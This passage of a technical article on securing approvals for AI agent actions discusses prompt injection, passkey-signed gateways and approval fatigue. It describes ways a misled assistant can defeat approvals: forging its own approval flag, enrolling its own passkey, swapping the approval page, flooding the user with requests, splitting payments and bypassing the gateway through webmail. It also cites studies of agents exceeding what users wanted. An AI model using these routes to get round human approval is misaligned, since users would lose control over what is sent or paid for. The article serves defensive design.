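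An extension could do the same for report.txt and add a line such as "made from salaries.xlsx" under the attachment. This works well when the assistant has read two or three files. Once the assistant has read the user's whole inbox, the same cautious assumption would link almost every new file to hundreds of emails, so the prompt would have to show only those that conflict with something the user has said.

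## Keeping the approval key out of the assistant's reach

An accurate prompt protects the user only if the software waits for the user's answer. If the assistant can mark its own request as approved, it can send report.txt to anyone while the user is still reading the prompt.

An approval is independent of the assistant if an attacker who takes over the assistant still can't produce the approval. Kodathala and colleagues borrow the idea from two-factor login. If a user types a password and a one-time code into the same phishing page, the attacker gets both, so against that attacker they are one factor. Independence therefore depends more on where a factor is kept and who can use it there than on what kind of factor it is.

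Even cautious assistants can get this wrong. *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week study in which testers attacked working AI agents, describes two agents that correctly distrusted a suspicious email but then checked with their owner through a chat account that might itself have been compromised. Another agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset, but both confirmations came from the person who had requested it, not from the owner.

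How independent an approval is also depends on what an attacker who takes over the assistant controls. Kodathala and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the model, its tools, the program that runs it and the whole computer. A browser assistant's model usually runs on the vendor's servers and can only propose tool calls. A prompt injection can change those proposals, but it cannot edit the service worker's records unless one of the tools allows it. An approval in the side panel can therefore be independent of a misled model, but not of an attacker who has taken over the extension or runs code with the user's privileges.

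### Who can create a valid approval

| Form of the approval | Who can create a valid one | Who can verify it later |
|---|---|---|
| A flag in the assistant's own process | Any code in that process, and anyone who can edit its saved state | Nobody, because the flag looks the same whoever set it |
| A shared-key code from a separate process | Any program that can read or use the key | Only someone with the key, who could also have forged the code |
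| A passkey signature from the user's phone | The phone, after the user unlocks the passkey | Anyone with the public key |

Kodathala and colleagues read the interfaces of the agent runtimes they audited and concluded that none produces an approval record that an outsider could verify. The runtimes store approvals as unsigned flags in the task's saved state, which is what most developers get by default. The researchers did not test whether an agent could set its own flag. They inferred that it could from the design, because an attacker who controls a process also controls the approval code inside it.

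A shared-key code is an improvement if the key is out of the assistant's reach. Wang used a separate process to issue his seven-field token, and that process never passed the key to Claude Code. But he acknowledges that his pilot left the key on disk. A programming assistant that can read files might find it there.

*aiAuthZ* (2026), an earlier design by Kodathala, checks the assistant's tool calls on a separate computer that the assistant has no login for. But its receipts use a shared key, so anyone who can verify a receipt can also make one. If a user denies approving a payment, the receipt cannot prove whether the user or the operator of that computer is telling the truth.

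Secure hardware in the user's laptop stops an attacker from copying a key, but a program on the laptop may still be able to use the key through the hardware, much as a page script can use a non-extractable browser key. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) points out that most desktop operating systems cannot prove which program requested a signature. Its design therefore also requires the user's passkey for risky actions.

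### How a passkey can sign an email

A passkey is a key pair for one website. An authenticator, such as a phone or a USB security key, holds the private key, and the website has the public key. Websites use passkeys through a standard called WebAuthn, whose current version is W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026). A normal login works as follows:

1. The website's server sends the browser a challenge, normally a random value.
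2. The browser writes the challenge and the page's origin into a short record and computes a hash of it.
3. The browser gives the authenticator this hash and the website's identifier.
4. The authenticator asks the user for a fingerprint, a PIN or a touch, and signs the hash together with some data of its own. Those data include whether the user was present and whether the authenticator verified who they were.
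5. The server checks the signature with the public key.

To turn this into an approval of an action, the server computes the challenge from the action's digest. Thales, a security company, documents a product that hashes a transaction's details together with a nonce and uses the result as the challenge. Authenticators need no changes because they process this challenge like any random one.

The authenticator cannot show the user what they are approving, though. It receives only a hash of the browser's record, not the challenge inside it. Even the challenge would not help, because it is also a hash and cannot be turned back into a recipient and a subject line. The phone can display the website's name and prompt for a fingerprint, but a web page has to display the email.

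#### A passkey that is also on the laptop

Many passkeys are synced, meaning the user's devices share copies. According to an earlier draft from W3C (2025), if a synced passkey is available on a laptop, the user gives the PIN or fingerprint on the laptop and never picks up the phone. The approval key is then on the same computer as the assistant, though an attacker would still have to get past the PIN or fingerprint check.

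The server can detect this risk because the authenticator's signed data include a flag that shows whether the passkey is eligible for backup. The authenticator cannot change that flag after creating the passkey. A server that requires phone approval can refuse passkeys with the flag set. Ganesan likewise recommends passkeys that cannot leave one device. But the laptop can also hold a single-device passkey, so the user has to create the approval passkey on the phone.

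The user should open the approval page on the phone as well. WebAuthn lets a laptop's browser request a signature from a linked phone, but then the laptop displays the email and the phone only reads the fingerprint.

### The email's path through the ASU gateway

Kodathala and colleagues built these ideas into the system they used for their experiments, called Agent Step-Up (ASU). Its centre is a gateway, a program on a separate computer that carries out actions for the assistant. For the email to boss@example.test, it works like this:

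1. **Request.** The assistant sends the tool call to the gateway, optionally with a description. It has a token that identifies its session, but no mail password and no approval key.
2. **Stored action.** The gateway puts the call into canonical form, computes its digest and checks its policy. If the policy requires approval, it stores the action and returns only an identifier. The assistant does not receive the prompt or the challenge.
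3. **Prompt.** The user opens the approval page on the phone. The page comes directly from the gateway and shows the email as built from the stored action.
4. **Signed challenge.** The user agrees and unlocks the passkey. The phone signs a challenge that contains the email's digest.
5. **Verification.** The gateway checks the signature against the user's registered public key. It also checks that the signature came from the right website and that the phone verified the user. It keeps the signature as a receipt.
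6. **Spending.** The assistant repeats its request with the identifier. In one indivisible step, the gateway changes the approval from "approved" to "consumed".
7. **Execution.** The gateway sends the email it stored in step 2. If the assistant has submitted different arguments this time, the gateway refuses and sends nothing.

The challenge in step 4 is a hash of five fields:

```
tag:           "ASU-APPROVAL-v2"
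digest:        the digest of the stored email
approval_id:   the identifier from step 2
nonce:         a fresh random value
grant_digest:  empty, or the digest of a standing grant
```

The tag marks the signature as an approval, so a signature from an ordinary login cannot serve as one. The last field is empty unless the user ticks "allow similar". If they do, the gateway writes the terms of the standing grant there, and the user's signature covers those terms as well as the email.

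The gateway writes the fields as a JSON object in canonical form before hashing them. If it joined the values together instead, different values could produce the same text. For example, an identifier of 12 followed by a nonce of 3 and an identifier of 1 followed by a nonce of 23 would both become 123, so a signature for one approval could pass as a signature for the other.

#### Measured delays

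The cryptography takes very little time. The researchers ran each operation 300 times on an Apple laptop and reported the medians.

| Operation | Median time |
|---|---|
| Checking the policy | 0.036 ms |
| Handling a call that needs approval | 3.5 ms |
| Verifying the passkey approval | 3.4 ms |
| Verifying a stored receipt later | 0.144 ms |

The gateway therefore spends about 7 milliseconds on an approved email before it goes out. These figures exclude network delays and the time the user takes to read and decide. Waiting for the message to reach the phone, then finding and unlocking the phone, would take the user seconds at best.

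### What the machine-checked proof covers

Kodathala and colleagues checked the whole protocol with Tamarin, the program they also used to test their single-use rule. They treated the assistant as an attacker that chooses every request, reads every reply from the gateway and every passkey signature, and can send the gateway any message.

The proof relies on three assumptions:

- The person decides from the trusted fields of the prompt, not from the assistant's description.
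- Enrolment is closed, which means that only the holder of the user's device can register that user's first passkey.
- The page that asks for the signature is honest, which means that it shows the action belonging to the challenge it passes on.

Some properties need all three assumptions and others need fewer.

| Property that Tamarin proved | Assumptions it needs |
|---|---|
| The gateway runs only an action that the person approved | All three |
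| The user's passkey signed the digest of the action that ran | Closed enrolment |
| Each approval leads to at most one execution | None |
| If an outsider's check of a receipt succeeds, the user's passkey signed exactly that approval | Closed enrolment |
| If that check succeeds, the person also approved the action | All three |

The researchers then removed one assumption at a time, and Tamarin found an attack in each case.

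If the user trusts the assistant's description, the phone can sign the digest of a large payment that the user believes is small, as in the forged payment to Alice.

If enrolment is open, the assistant registers its own passkey for a user without one, and then approves its own requests. This is the most damaging failure because the signatures no longer come from the user. ASU prevents it by requiring a one-time code to register the first passkey. The user must receive this code through a channel that the assistant cannot read.

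A malicious approval page can show the user the email to the boss while asking the phone to sign the challenge for a different email. The authenticator cannot warn the user because it never receives either email. In the Bybit theft, the altered Safe{Wallet} website made a similar substitution. ASU's assistant cannot alter the approval page, but an attacker who takes over the gateway's website could.

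The researchers also modelled six weaker designs. Replacing the passkey with a shared-key code removed only an outsider's ability to verify the approval. A shared key can therefore protect the user against the assistant just as well, as long as the assistant cannot reach it. The passkey is worth the extra work mainly when the user and the gateway's operator might later disagree, or when a shared key is hard to keep safe.

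Tamarin's results matched the researchers' predictions for all 53 statements, including those they expected to be false. This is strong evidence about the protocol, but a mistake in the gateway code that implements it could still break a property that holds in the model. The model also leaves out expiry times and any free text that a standing grant allows to vary.

### What an outsider can verify

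Suppose an employee's assistant emailed report.txt to a competitor, and the employee denies approving it. The employer gives an auditor the stored email, the other challenge fields, the signed data and the employee's public key. The auditor can then recompute the email's digest and the challenge, and check the signature, without access to the gateway or any secret key.

If the check succeeds, the employee's passkey signed an approval for that exact email. The employee could still argue that the page had shown something else, and the signature would not disprove this. The auditor also needs the enrolment record as evidence that the public key belongs to the employee.

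Receipts can't show that the record is complete, because the gateway's operator could delete some of them. ASU links its log entries with hashes and protects them with a secret key, so someone without the key cannot rewrite the log unnoticed. The operator, however, has the key. Ganesan proposes sending the latest hash in the log to every service the assistant contacts. Each service would then have independent evidence of what the log contained at that time.

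### The second device made no measurable difference

Surprisingly, the phone did not stop any additional attacks in the experiments. Kodathala and colleagues compared ASU with a simpler version that showed the same trusted prompt on the assistant's own computer, without a phone or a signature. The scripted attacks succeeded at the same rate against both versions in 137 of the 140 combinations of an attack and a simulated approver. The two versions also gave identical results in every comparison on the AgentDojo cases.

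The three differences arose from an "allow similar" option that only the phone version offered, not from the phone itself. The assistant tried to use this option for a new recipient. The option protected the approver that read only prominent details, because the software refused to extend the grant to that recipient. For the approver that often agreed without reading, it raised the attack's success rate from 30 to 70 per cent, because one careless click on the standing grant also approved the emails that followed.

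The test could not have shown a benefit against a compromised computer, because the simulated attacker controlled the assistant but never the computer's screen. The prompt on the computer was therefore as trustworthy as the one on the phone. An attacker who could draw on the screen or press its buttons could have defeated the simpler version. The researchers acknowledge this and base their case for the phone on the threat model and the proof. They consider a second device justified when the assistant's computer may be compromised or when someone has to prove the approval to others later.

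People might also read more carefully on a separate device, or less carefully on a small screen. The experiments had no human participants, so they provide no evidence either way.

For a browser assistant, the side panel already keeps out page scripts and other extensions, so approving on a phone adds little protection against them. It could help against a misled assistant that can operate the whole desktop, or against code running with the user's privileges. But such an attacker may not need an approval, because if the user is logged in to webmail, it can write an email there and click "Send". Moving the approval to the phone is useful only if the computer can no longer send email without that approval.

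### Putting a browser extension behind a gateway

ASU is not a browser extension, and using its design in one would change what the service worker does. In the running example, the service worker checks whether an approval is valid and then sends the email itself. With a gateway, the worker would only pass on requests.

The gateway would need its own access to the user's mailbox through the mail service's API, which the user would grant once, when enrolling the phone. The extension would have to give up its own permission to send mail. It would also have to upload report.txt with the request, because otherwise the gateway could not compute a digest of the file or be sure of sending the same contents later. The developer would have to write a schema for each tool, since ASU asks for approval whenever a tool lacks one.

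Other designs keep credentials away from the assistant. In *SUDP* (2026), a separate custodian holds the user's credentials in sealed form and performs only the operation the user has signed. The assistant can trigger that operation but never receives anything it could reuse. In *aiAuthZ*, the assistant refers to a credential by name, and a broker grants access only after authorising the request.

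The gateway becomes a valuable target because it can act in the accounts of everyone who uses it. Kodathala and colleagues assume that nobody has compromised it. An attacker who took it over could send email without any approval, and this could be detected only afterwards, from the missing receipts. If the assistant's vendor runs the gateway, users must trust the vendor with permanent access to their accounts. An employer could run one for its staff, but few individuals would want to maintain their own.

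Ganesan's design relies less on a central gateway. A program outside the assistant's control holds a separate key for each online service, and the service itself verifies the user's passkey signature before it accepts a risky action. A mail service, for example, could refuse to send any email that lacks a valid approval, no matter who requested it. But mail services would have to support this, and Ganesan has not yet built the system or measured its performance.

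### Actions that would bypass the gateway

A gateway can check only the actions that pass through it, and a browser assistant has many other ways to act:

- It can click "Send" on a webmail page where the user is logged in. The browser attaches the session cookie, and the mail service treats the email as the user's own.
- It can submit a form on any other site where the user is logged in, such as a shop or a bank.
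- It can send data out by typing them into a web page, or by opening an address that contains them.
- It can download files, or change files on the computer if it has a tool for that. These actions need no online credential. Ganesan's program would not see them either, because it signs only requests to online services.

The gateway's policy can leave another gap. In one test by Kodathala and colleagues, the assistant saved a false entry to its memory and claimed that the user had asked for it. The policy allowed such entries without approval, so the attack succeeded against every design. The researchers conclude that software should never skip an approval just because the assistant claims the user made the request.

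The most reliable way to close the webmail route is to run the assistant in a separate browser profile where the user is not logged in to mail. The assistant could still read messages through the gateway or with a read-only credential. A session cookie cannot be limited to reading, because a page that lets the assistant read the inbox also has a "Send" button.

This removes much of what makes a browser assistant useful, because people use one partly to operate websites that have no programming interface, in accounts where they are already logged in. As a compromise, a vendor could send email and payments through the gateway and leave other websites to the browser, with approvals in the side panel. The separate profile would then have to be logged out of the mail and payment sites but could stay logged in elsewhere. An attacker who took over the computer could still misuse the accounts logged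 in there, but could not send the user's email from that profile.

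## What specific approvals cost users and developers

The assistant has to ask more often when approvals are narrower. An approval tied to one exact action is used up once that action happens, so if the assistant emails a report to boss@example.test every Friday, the user gets 52 prompts a year. A single standing grant could cover all of those emails.

More informative prompts also take longer to answer. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 16.3 seconds with a short description, 23.4 seconds with the exact arguments, and 38.6 seconds with the full log. The volunteers' average score on a standard workload questionnaire rose from 27.3 to 31.6 and then 44.3. For someone who answers 20 prompts a day, moving from descriptions to exact arguments would add more than two minutes. That is a small burden if the user reads the prompts, but there is good evidence that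 many don't.

### How often users agree

Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier engineering article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives 93 per cent. Most prompts concern harmless commands that a careful person would also approve, so these rates do not prove carelessness.

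A better test is whether people refuse a dangerous prompt. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to do programming work in a test environment. The testers knew they were in a study, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

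Anthropic does not report whether it randomized how many prompts a tester saw before the dangerous one, so some of the fall may come from testers who clicked quickly and therefore reached later prompts. The testers' own files were not at risk, and Anthropic published the result to support making automated approval the default. Even so, frequent prompts would offer much protection only if real users were several times more careful than these testers.

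Users also avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any program in a language such as Python, which is almost the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Requiring exact approval for every step may therefore lead users to write broad rules or switch off the checks.

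*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports about agents and users' files, found automatic approval in 80 of them and uninformative prompts in 31. Some users had switched on automatic approval because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. The reports don't show how risky automatic approval is, since they leave out sessions where nothing went wrong.

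### Habituation to warnings

Habituation is a weakening response to something a person sees repeatedly. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) used brain scans and eye tracking to measure it as people viewed security warnings over a five-day working week. Attention fell with repetition and recovered only partly overnight, so it still declined over the week.

The researchers then followed people for three weeks as they installed apps on their mobile devices and saw warnings about the permissions each app requested. Participants heeded the warnings much less as the weeks passed. Some saw warnings that kept changing in appearance, for example with a new symbol, a red background or a short shake. Their adherence fell more slowly and was still high after three weeks. BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018), a summary from the researchers'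 university, reports that such changes helped users heed warnings "20 percent more of the time".

Vance and colleagues review an older experiment that is closer to the problem of a swapped recipient. After people had seen the same dialog many times in quick succession, its text changed, and only 14 per cent immediately noticed the change.

Habituation can also carry over from one kind of message to another. *The Fog of Warnings* (2025) reports three experiments, two of them in the field, in which people used to ordinary notifications were less attentive to security warnings they had never seen before. The effect was weaker when the warning looked different from the notifications or required a different kind of response.

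If an assistant uses the same box for "Open this page?" and "Pay 900 euros?", users are likely to learn to click through the second question without reading it. The payment prompt should look different, and could ask the user to select the payee instead of pressing the usual button. It is better to vary prompts by type of action than at random, so that recipients always appear where users have learned to look.

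### Flooding the user with requests

A misled assistant can ask again after a refusal. Suppose the user carelessly accepts each unwanted request with a probability of 5 per cent, independently of the others. The chance of at least one acceptance in *n* requests is

1 − 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>,

which is about 64 per cent for 20 requests and about 14 per cent for three. Limiting the number of requests helps a great deal under these assumptions, but they are generous to the user. Habituation makes later acceptances more likely, and the testers in Anthropic's study approved a single dangerous command 86 per cent of the time.

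Kodathala and colleagues tested flooding against the simulated approver that reads only prominent details. Without limits, the attack always succeeded. Their gateway's default limits are fairly strict:

- Each session can have one open request, and each user can have three across all sessions.
- Identical repeats count as one request.
- A session can make at most six calls a minute.
- Three refusals lock the assistant out.

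With limits in place, flooding still succeeded between 45 and 60 per cent of the time. This is roughly what we would expect, since someone who misses the problem in each of three requests 20 per cent of the time has a 49 per cent chance of approving at least one. Limits reduce the attacker's chances but do not make the user more attentive. The exact rates depend on the researchers' assumptions about attention, and the 95 per cent interval for the default policy runs from 39 to 78 per cent.

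The researchers could measure flooding in seven agent runtimes, and none of them limited it. In five, a single turn of the model opened 20 approval requests. Microsoft's toolkit, which did well in the binding tests, opened 50 and leaves limits to the application built on it. Developers who use any of these have to add the limits themselves. A lockout will sometimes block an honest assistant whose user has refused three badly worded drafts, so the user needs a way to lift it that the assistant can't access.

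### Asking only above a risk threshold

Under a threshold rule, the user has to approve an action only if it is risky enough, for example if a payment exceeds 50 euros or the recipient is new. That approval can still cover every detail of the action. Actions below the threshold need no approval, so only the rule limits what the assistant can do.

Kodathala and colleagues simulated several rules with an approver who became more likely to agree with each prompt in a ten-task session.

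| When the software asked | Share of sessions with a successful attack |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.62 |
| For every action | 0.35 |
| Only for amounts and new payees | 0.31 |

Under the selective rule, careless approvals almost disappeared, but 0.25 of the 0.31 came from attacks that the software allowed without asking the user. The ranking changed with the assumed rate of fatigue, so the experiment does not identify a best rule. It does show that asking less often helps only if the remaining questions are about the right actions.

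Attackers can also split a large payment into small ones. In the researchers' tests, this always worked when the rule checked each payment separately and never worked when it added them up. Their default policy counts every action a user's assistant takes except reading, and prompts the user again after five actions or 200 dollars within ten minutes, even if the user has given a standing grant.

Thresholds can keep the number of approval prompts low in ordinary use. On 97 harmless tasks from AgentDojo, the designs that tied approvals to exact actions averaged 0.75 prompts per task.

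### Approving a plan

According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it shows them but 3 per cent of individual permission requests. A plan appears once, while the user is thinking about the task, so people may well read it more carefully. But many probably reject a plan because they want a different approach, so the higher rate doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step.

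Approving a plan usually restricts the assistant very little. In the older version of Claude's side panel, a plan lists the websites the assistant will use and the approach it will take. Code can restrict the assistant to the listed websites, but it cannot reliably enforce an approach described in a sentence. An email's recipient and text may not be decided when the user approves the plan, so sending the email still needs its own approval.

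Approval of a plan can be bound to exact actions if their details are ready. For example, if the assistant has drafted 12 invitations, the panel could list every address and the shared text. One approval could then cover a digest of the whole list and allow each invitation to be sent once. The user would answer one prompt instead of 12, but would have to read a longer one.

### Standing grants with limits

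A standing grant reduces the number of approval prompts by leaving some details open. The "allow similar" grants that Kodathala and colleagues built let only amounts and free text vary, within limits. Each grant applies to one tool in one session and has a maximum number of uses, a total cap and an expiry time.

A grant that ends with the session would suit ten short emails to the boss this afternoon, but not a report every Friday. For the weekly report, a developer would have to let the grant last beyond the session and cover a file whose contents change. Restricting the grant to files named report.txt would not be enough, because a misled assistant could copy salaries.xlsx into a file with that name. It is safer to limit the grant to messages without attachments and ask the user to approve each new attachment.

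In the researchers' test with a new recipient, such a grant cut the attack's success rate from 20 per cent to zero for the simulated approver that read only prominent details, but raised it from 30 to 70 per cent for the careless one. Each rate comes from only 20 trials. One careless click can approve several later actions, so a grant should be a separate option from "Allow", with its limits shown beside it.

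#### Rules that users write in advance

It is also unclear whether ordinary users want to decide in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who did not work in software supervised an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's requests, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group was asked to approve every action. A second group was asked only about the actions that a language model passed on to them. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

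| Method | Prompts per person | Total time | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 142 seconds | 59.6% |
| A model decides which actions to ask about | 10.0 | 120 seconds | 53.9% |
| The user's own rules | 10.9 | 129 seconds | 39.6% |

The people who set rules saw fewer prompts than those who approved everything, but they blocked less, and the time they saved was too small to be statistically reliable. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. Of the 148 unrequested actions that ran in this group, people had approved 133 individually, and the other 15 ran automatically.

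The results are less alarming than they look, because some participants may have been happy to buy $12 of travel insurance they hadn't asked for when no real money was involved. Yan also recruited extra people for the rules group alone, so assignment to groups was not fully random. After correction for multiple comparisons, the rules group's blocking rate was significantly lower than that of the group that approved everything, but not significantly lower than that of the group with the model. Still, developers can't count on users to write rules that decide many approvals in advance.

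### Letting a model approve

An automated approver replaces most of the user's decisions with a model's. In Claude Code, as Anthropic describes it, searches and file reads run without a check. So do edits inside the project folder, because version control lets the user review them afterwards. A classifier examines almost everything else before it runs. It receives the user's messages and the assistant's tool calls, but not the assistant's explanations or the content the assistant has read, so neither can influence it directly. A fast filter first flags actions that look suspicious, and only those get a slower review.

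The classifier causes few interruptions: in a test on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, it wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions. It also missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the assistant had gone beyond what the user wanted.

The classifier judges one exact call, and the software can ensure that only this call runs. But the classifier infers the user's consent from the conversation, so that consent is not bound to the call. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user had said as approval. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change does not authorise overwriting a shared project's history.

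The classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same dangerous commands, far more than the paid testers did. The testers had refused only six of the 116 it missed, so having similar people check the commands it allowed would have added very little. Careful reviewers might do much better, and Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to systems in active use.

After a warning, a system can ask the user or block the action. In Yan's study, the model passed all seven unrequested actions to the user, and people approved 46 per cent of them. Claude Code's classifier blocks the action, and the assistant then usually looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software returns to manual approval. Blocking protects inattentive users better, but it sometimes stops actions they wanted. In October 2026, Anthropic announced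 that automated approval would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans, so the choice between asking and blocking now affects many people who never write code.

### Acting without asking

An autonomous mode removes the remaining prompts. LayerX says "Act without asking" existed so that Claude could keep working without repeated confirmations. In such a mode, the user doesn't approve specific actions, and the assistant is limited only by its access to websites and by whatever the developer blocks outright. In ClaudeBleed, the mode also let the original attack work in full.

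Fixed limits can still be useful. In its 2025 pilot, Anthropic kept some safeguards for highly sensitive actions in autonomous mode and blocked Claude from whole categories of websites, including financial services. These blocks apply even when the user isn't paying attention, but they also stop legitimate work.

An autonomous mode is reasonable for comparing prices on public websites in a browser profile with no logged-in accounts, but it is hard to justify in a profile that is logged in to the user's mail and bank. The mode should turn off when the task ends, because the user may forget that it is on.

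### Describing every tool

Exact approvals mainly give developers more code to write and maintain. The gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built has about 5,600 lines of Python, a 610-line approval page and 410 test functions. Some of that code handles signed receipts and a connection to MCP, so an extension that keeps approvals in its own service worker would need less.

Each tool needs a closed schema, and somebody has to update it whenever the tool gains an argument. The number of tools adds up quickly, as Yan collected 538 from just 36 MCP servers. Users get more prompts if any tool is left without a schema.

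A language model can help sort tools by risk, but not reliably enough to decide alone. Yan had a model label tools by what they could do, such as spend or delete, using their names, descriptions and argument lists. On 100 unseen tools, its full set of labels matched the human labels 69 per cent of the time. In a simulation across all the labelled tools, a "never" rule failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools it should have blocked. Repeated runs gave different action labels for five of ten difficult tools. A developer could use such labels as a first draft and check them by hand.

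Canonical forms cause trouble when programs in different languages must produce the same digest, as happened with Microsoft's decimal numbers. The simplest fix is to avoid decimals and store money as a whole number of cents. The developer should also keep a shared set of example actions with their expected digests and test every implementation against it before each release.

### Changing keys and versions

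A vendor that signs requests on its server will eventually have to replace the signing key. A planned change takes four steps:

1. Release an extension that accepts both the old and the new public key.
2. Wait until nearly all users have installed it.
3. Start signing with the new key.
4. Release an extension that accepts only the new key.

If someone has stolen the old key, the vendor has to release a version that refuses it immediately, and users remain exposed until they install that version.

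Users who sign approvals on a phone need a way to register a new one if they lose it. As with the first phone, the assistant must not have access to the registration code, so the code could come by post or through an employer's help desk.

A vendor can update its website within minutes, but some browsers may run an old extension for weeks. Each message should therefore include its format version, and the extension should reject versions it does not support. The extension must not fall back to an older, unsigned format, because a hostile script could then pose as an old page. The vendor can support the previous signed format for a limited time and then ask users to update.

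An update can also arrive while an approval is pending. If the new version writes actions in a different canonical form, the digests will no longer match. The extension should then show the action again instead of converting the old approval, since a conversion mistake could approve something the user never saw.

### Assistive technology and automated tests

A prompt that works well on a screen can be tiring to hear. A screen reader may read the whole prompt aloud, so the recipients and warnings should come first and the labels should be short. Warnings also need to be in words, because some users can't see red backgrounds or shaking boxes.

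If the panel ignores clicks for half a second after every change, it should not keep changing while the user is trying to press a button. Starting the two-minute expiry when the user clicks, rather than when the prompt appears, gives slow readers as much time as they need. The extension must accept clicks from voice-control software.

Automated tests must press "Allow" without a person. A hidden setting that turns approvals off is risky because an attacker may find it if it reaches the released product. Kodathala and colleagues left the gateway's normal checks on and replaced the phone with a software authenticator. For a side panel, a test program can use the browser's debugging interface, whose clicks the browser treats as trusted. The tests should change one field at a time after approval and confirm that the extension refuses the action every time.

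### When an approval expires

An approval may expire because the user's connection dropped or the computer went to sleep. What the extension should do next depends on whether it has already used the token.

If the token is unused, the action has not run, and the extension can show the user the same stored action and ask for a new decision. It should not renew the approval automatically, because that would defeat the purpose of the expiry time. If the token was used but no reply arrived, the extension should check what happened before asking again, as with any lost reply.

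Unanswered requests should also expire. A user who returns from lunch to 15 open prompts is likely to approve them without reading, so the extension could instead show a short list and let the user select the actions they still want. It would then show a separate prompt for each selected action with current details, since a price or an attachment may have changed.

### Matching the approval to the action

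Users already adjust their supervision to the risk. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that permission decisions depended on the action's scope and risk, the task and the environment. Participants also cared whether they could undo the action and work out afterwards what had happened. In Anthropic's customer story *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer uses the automated approver for all his own programming but switches back to manual review for work that affects other teams.

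The table below applies these considerations to a browser assistant. Nobody has tested this combination, and the caps are only examples.

| Kind of action | Proportionate approval | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reading public pages in a profile with no logged-in accounts | None | There is little to leak and nothing to undo |
| Reading mail or private files | A grant for one mailbox or folder, for one task | Reading changes nothing, but gives a misled assistant data to leak |
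| Drafting an email, or editing a file with saved versions | None for each step; a list of changes at the end | The user can check and undo the work |
| Sending short emails without attachments to one known recipient | A grant for that recipient, such as five messages today | The recipient is fixed, and the cap limits the harm from bad wording |
| Sending an attachment, or writing to someone new | Exact approval in the side panel | The assistant can't take back what it has sent |
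| Repeating a small payment to the same payee | A grant with a cap per payment, a total cap and an expiry date | The possible loss is known in advance |
| Making a large payment, or paying someone new | Exact, single-use approval on the user's phone | The loss may be large and permanent, and such payments are rare enough to justify the delay |
| Publishing something, or deleting it permanently | Exact approval that shows the full text or lists every item | Other people may see the result, or nobody may be able to restore it |
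| Running a program | A sandbox, plus exact approval for access outside it | The command may not reveal what the program does |
| Changing passwords or the assistant's own permissions | The user does it without the assistant | A single mistake could disable the checks on every later action |
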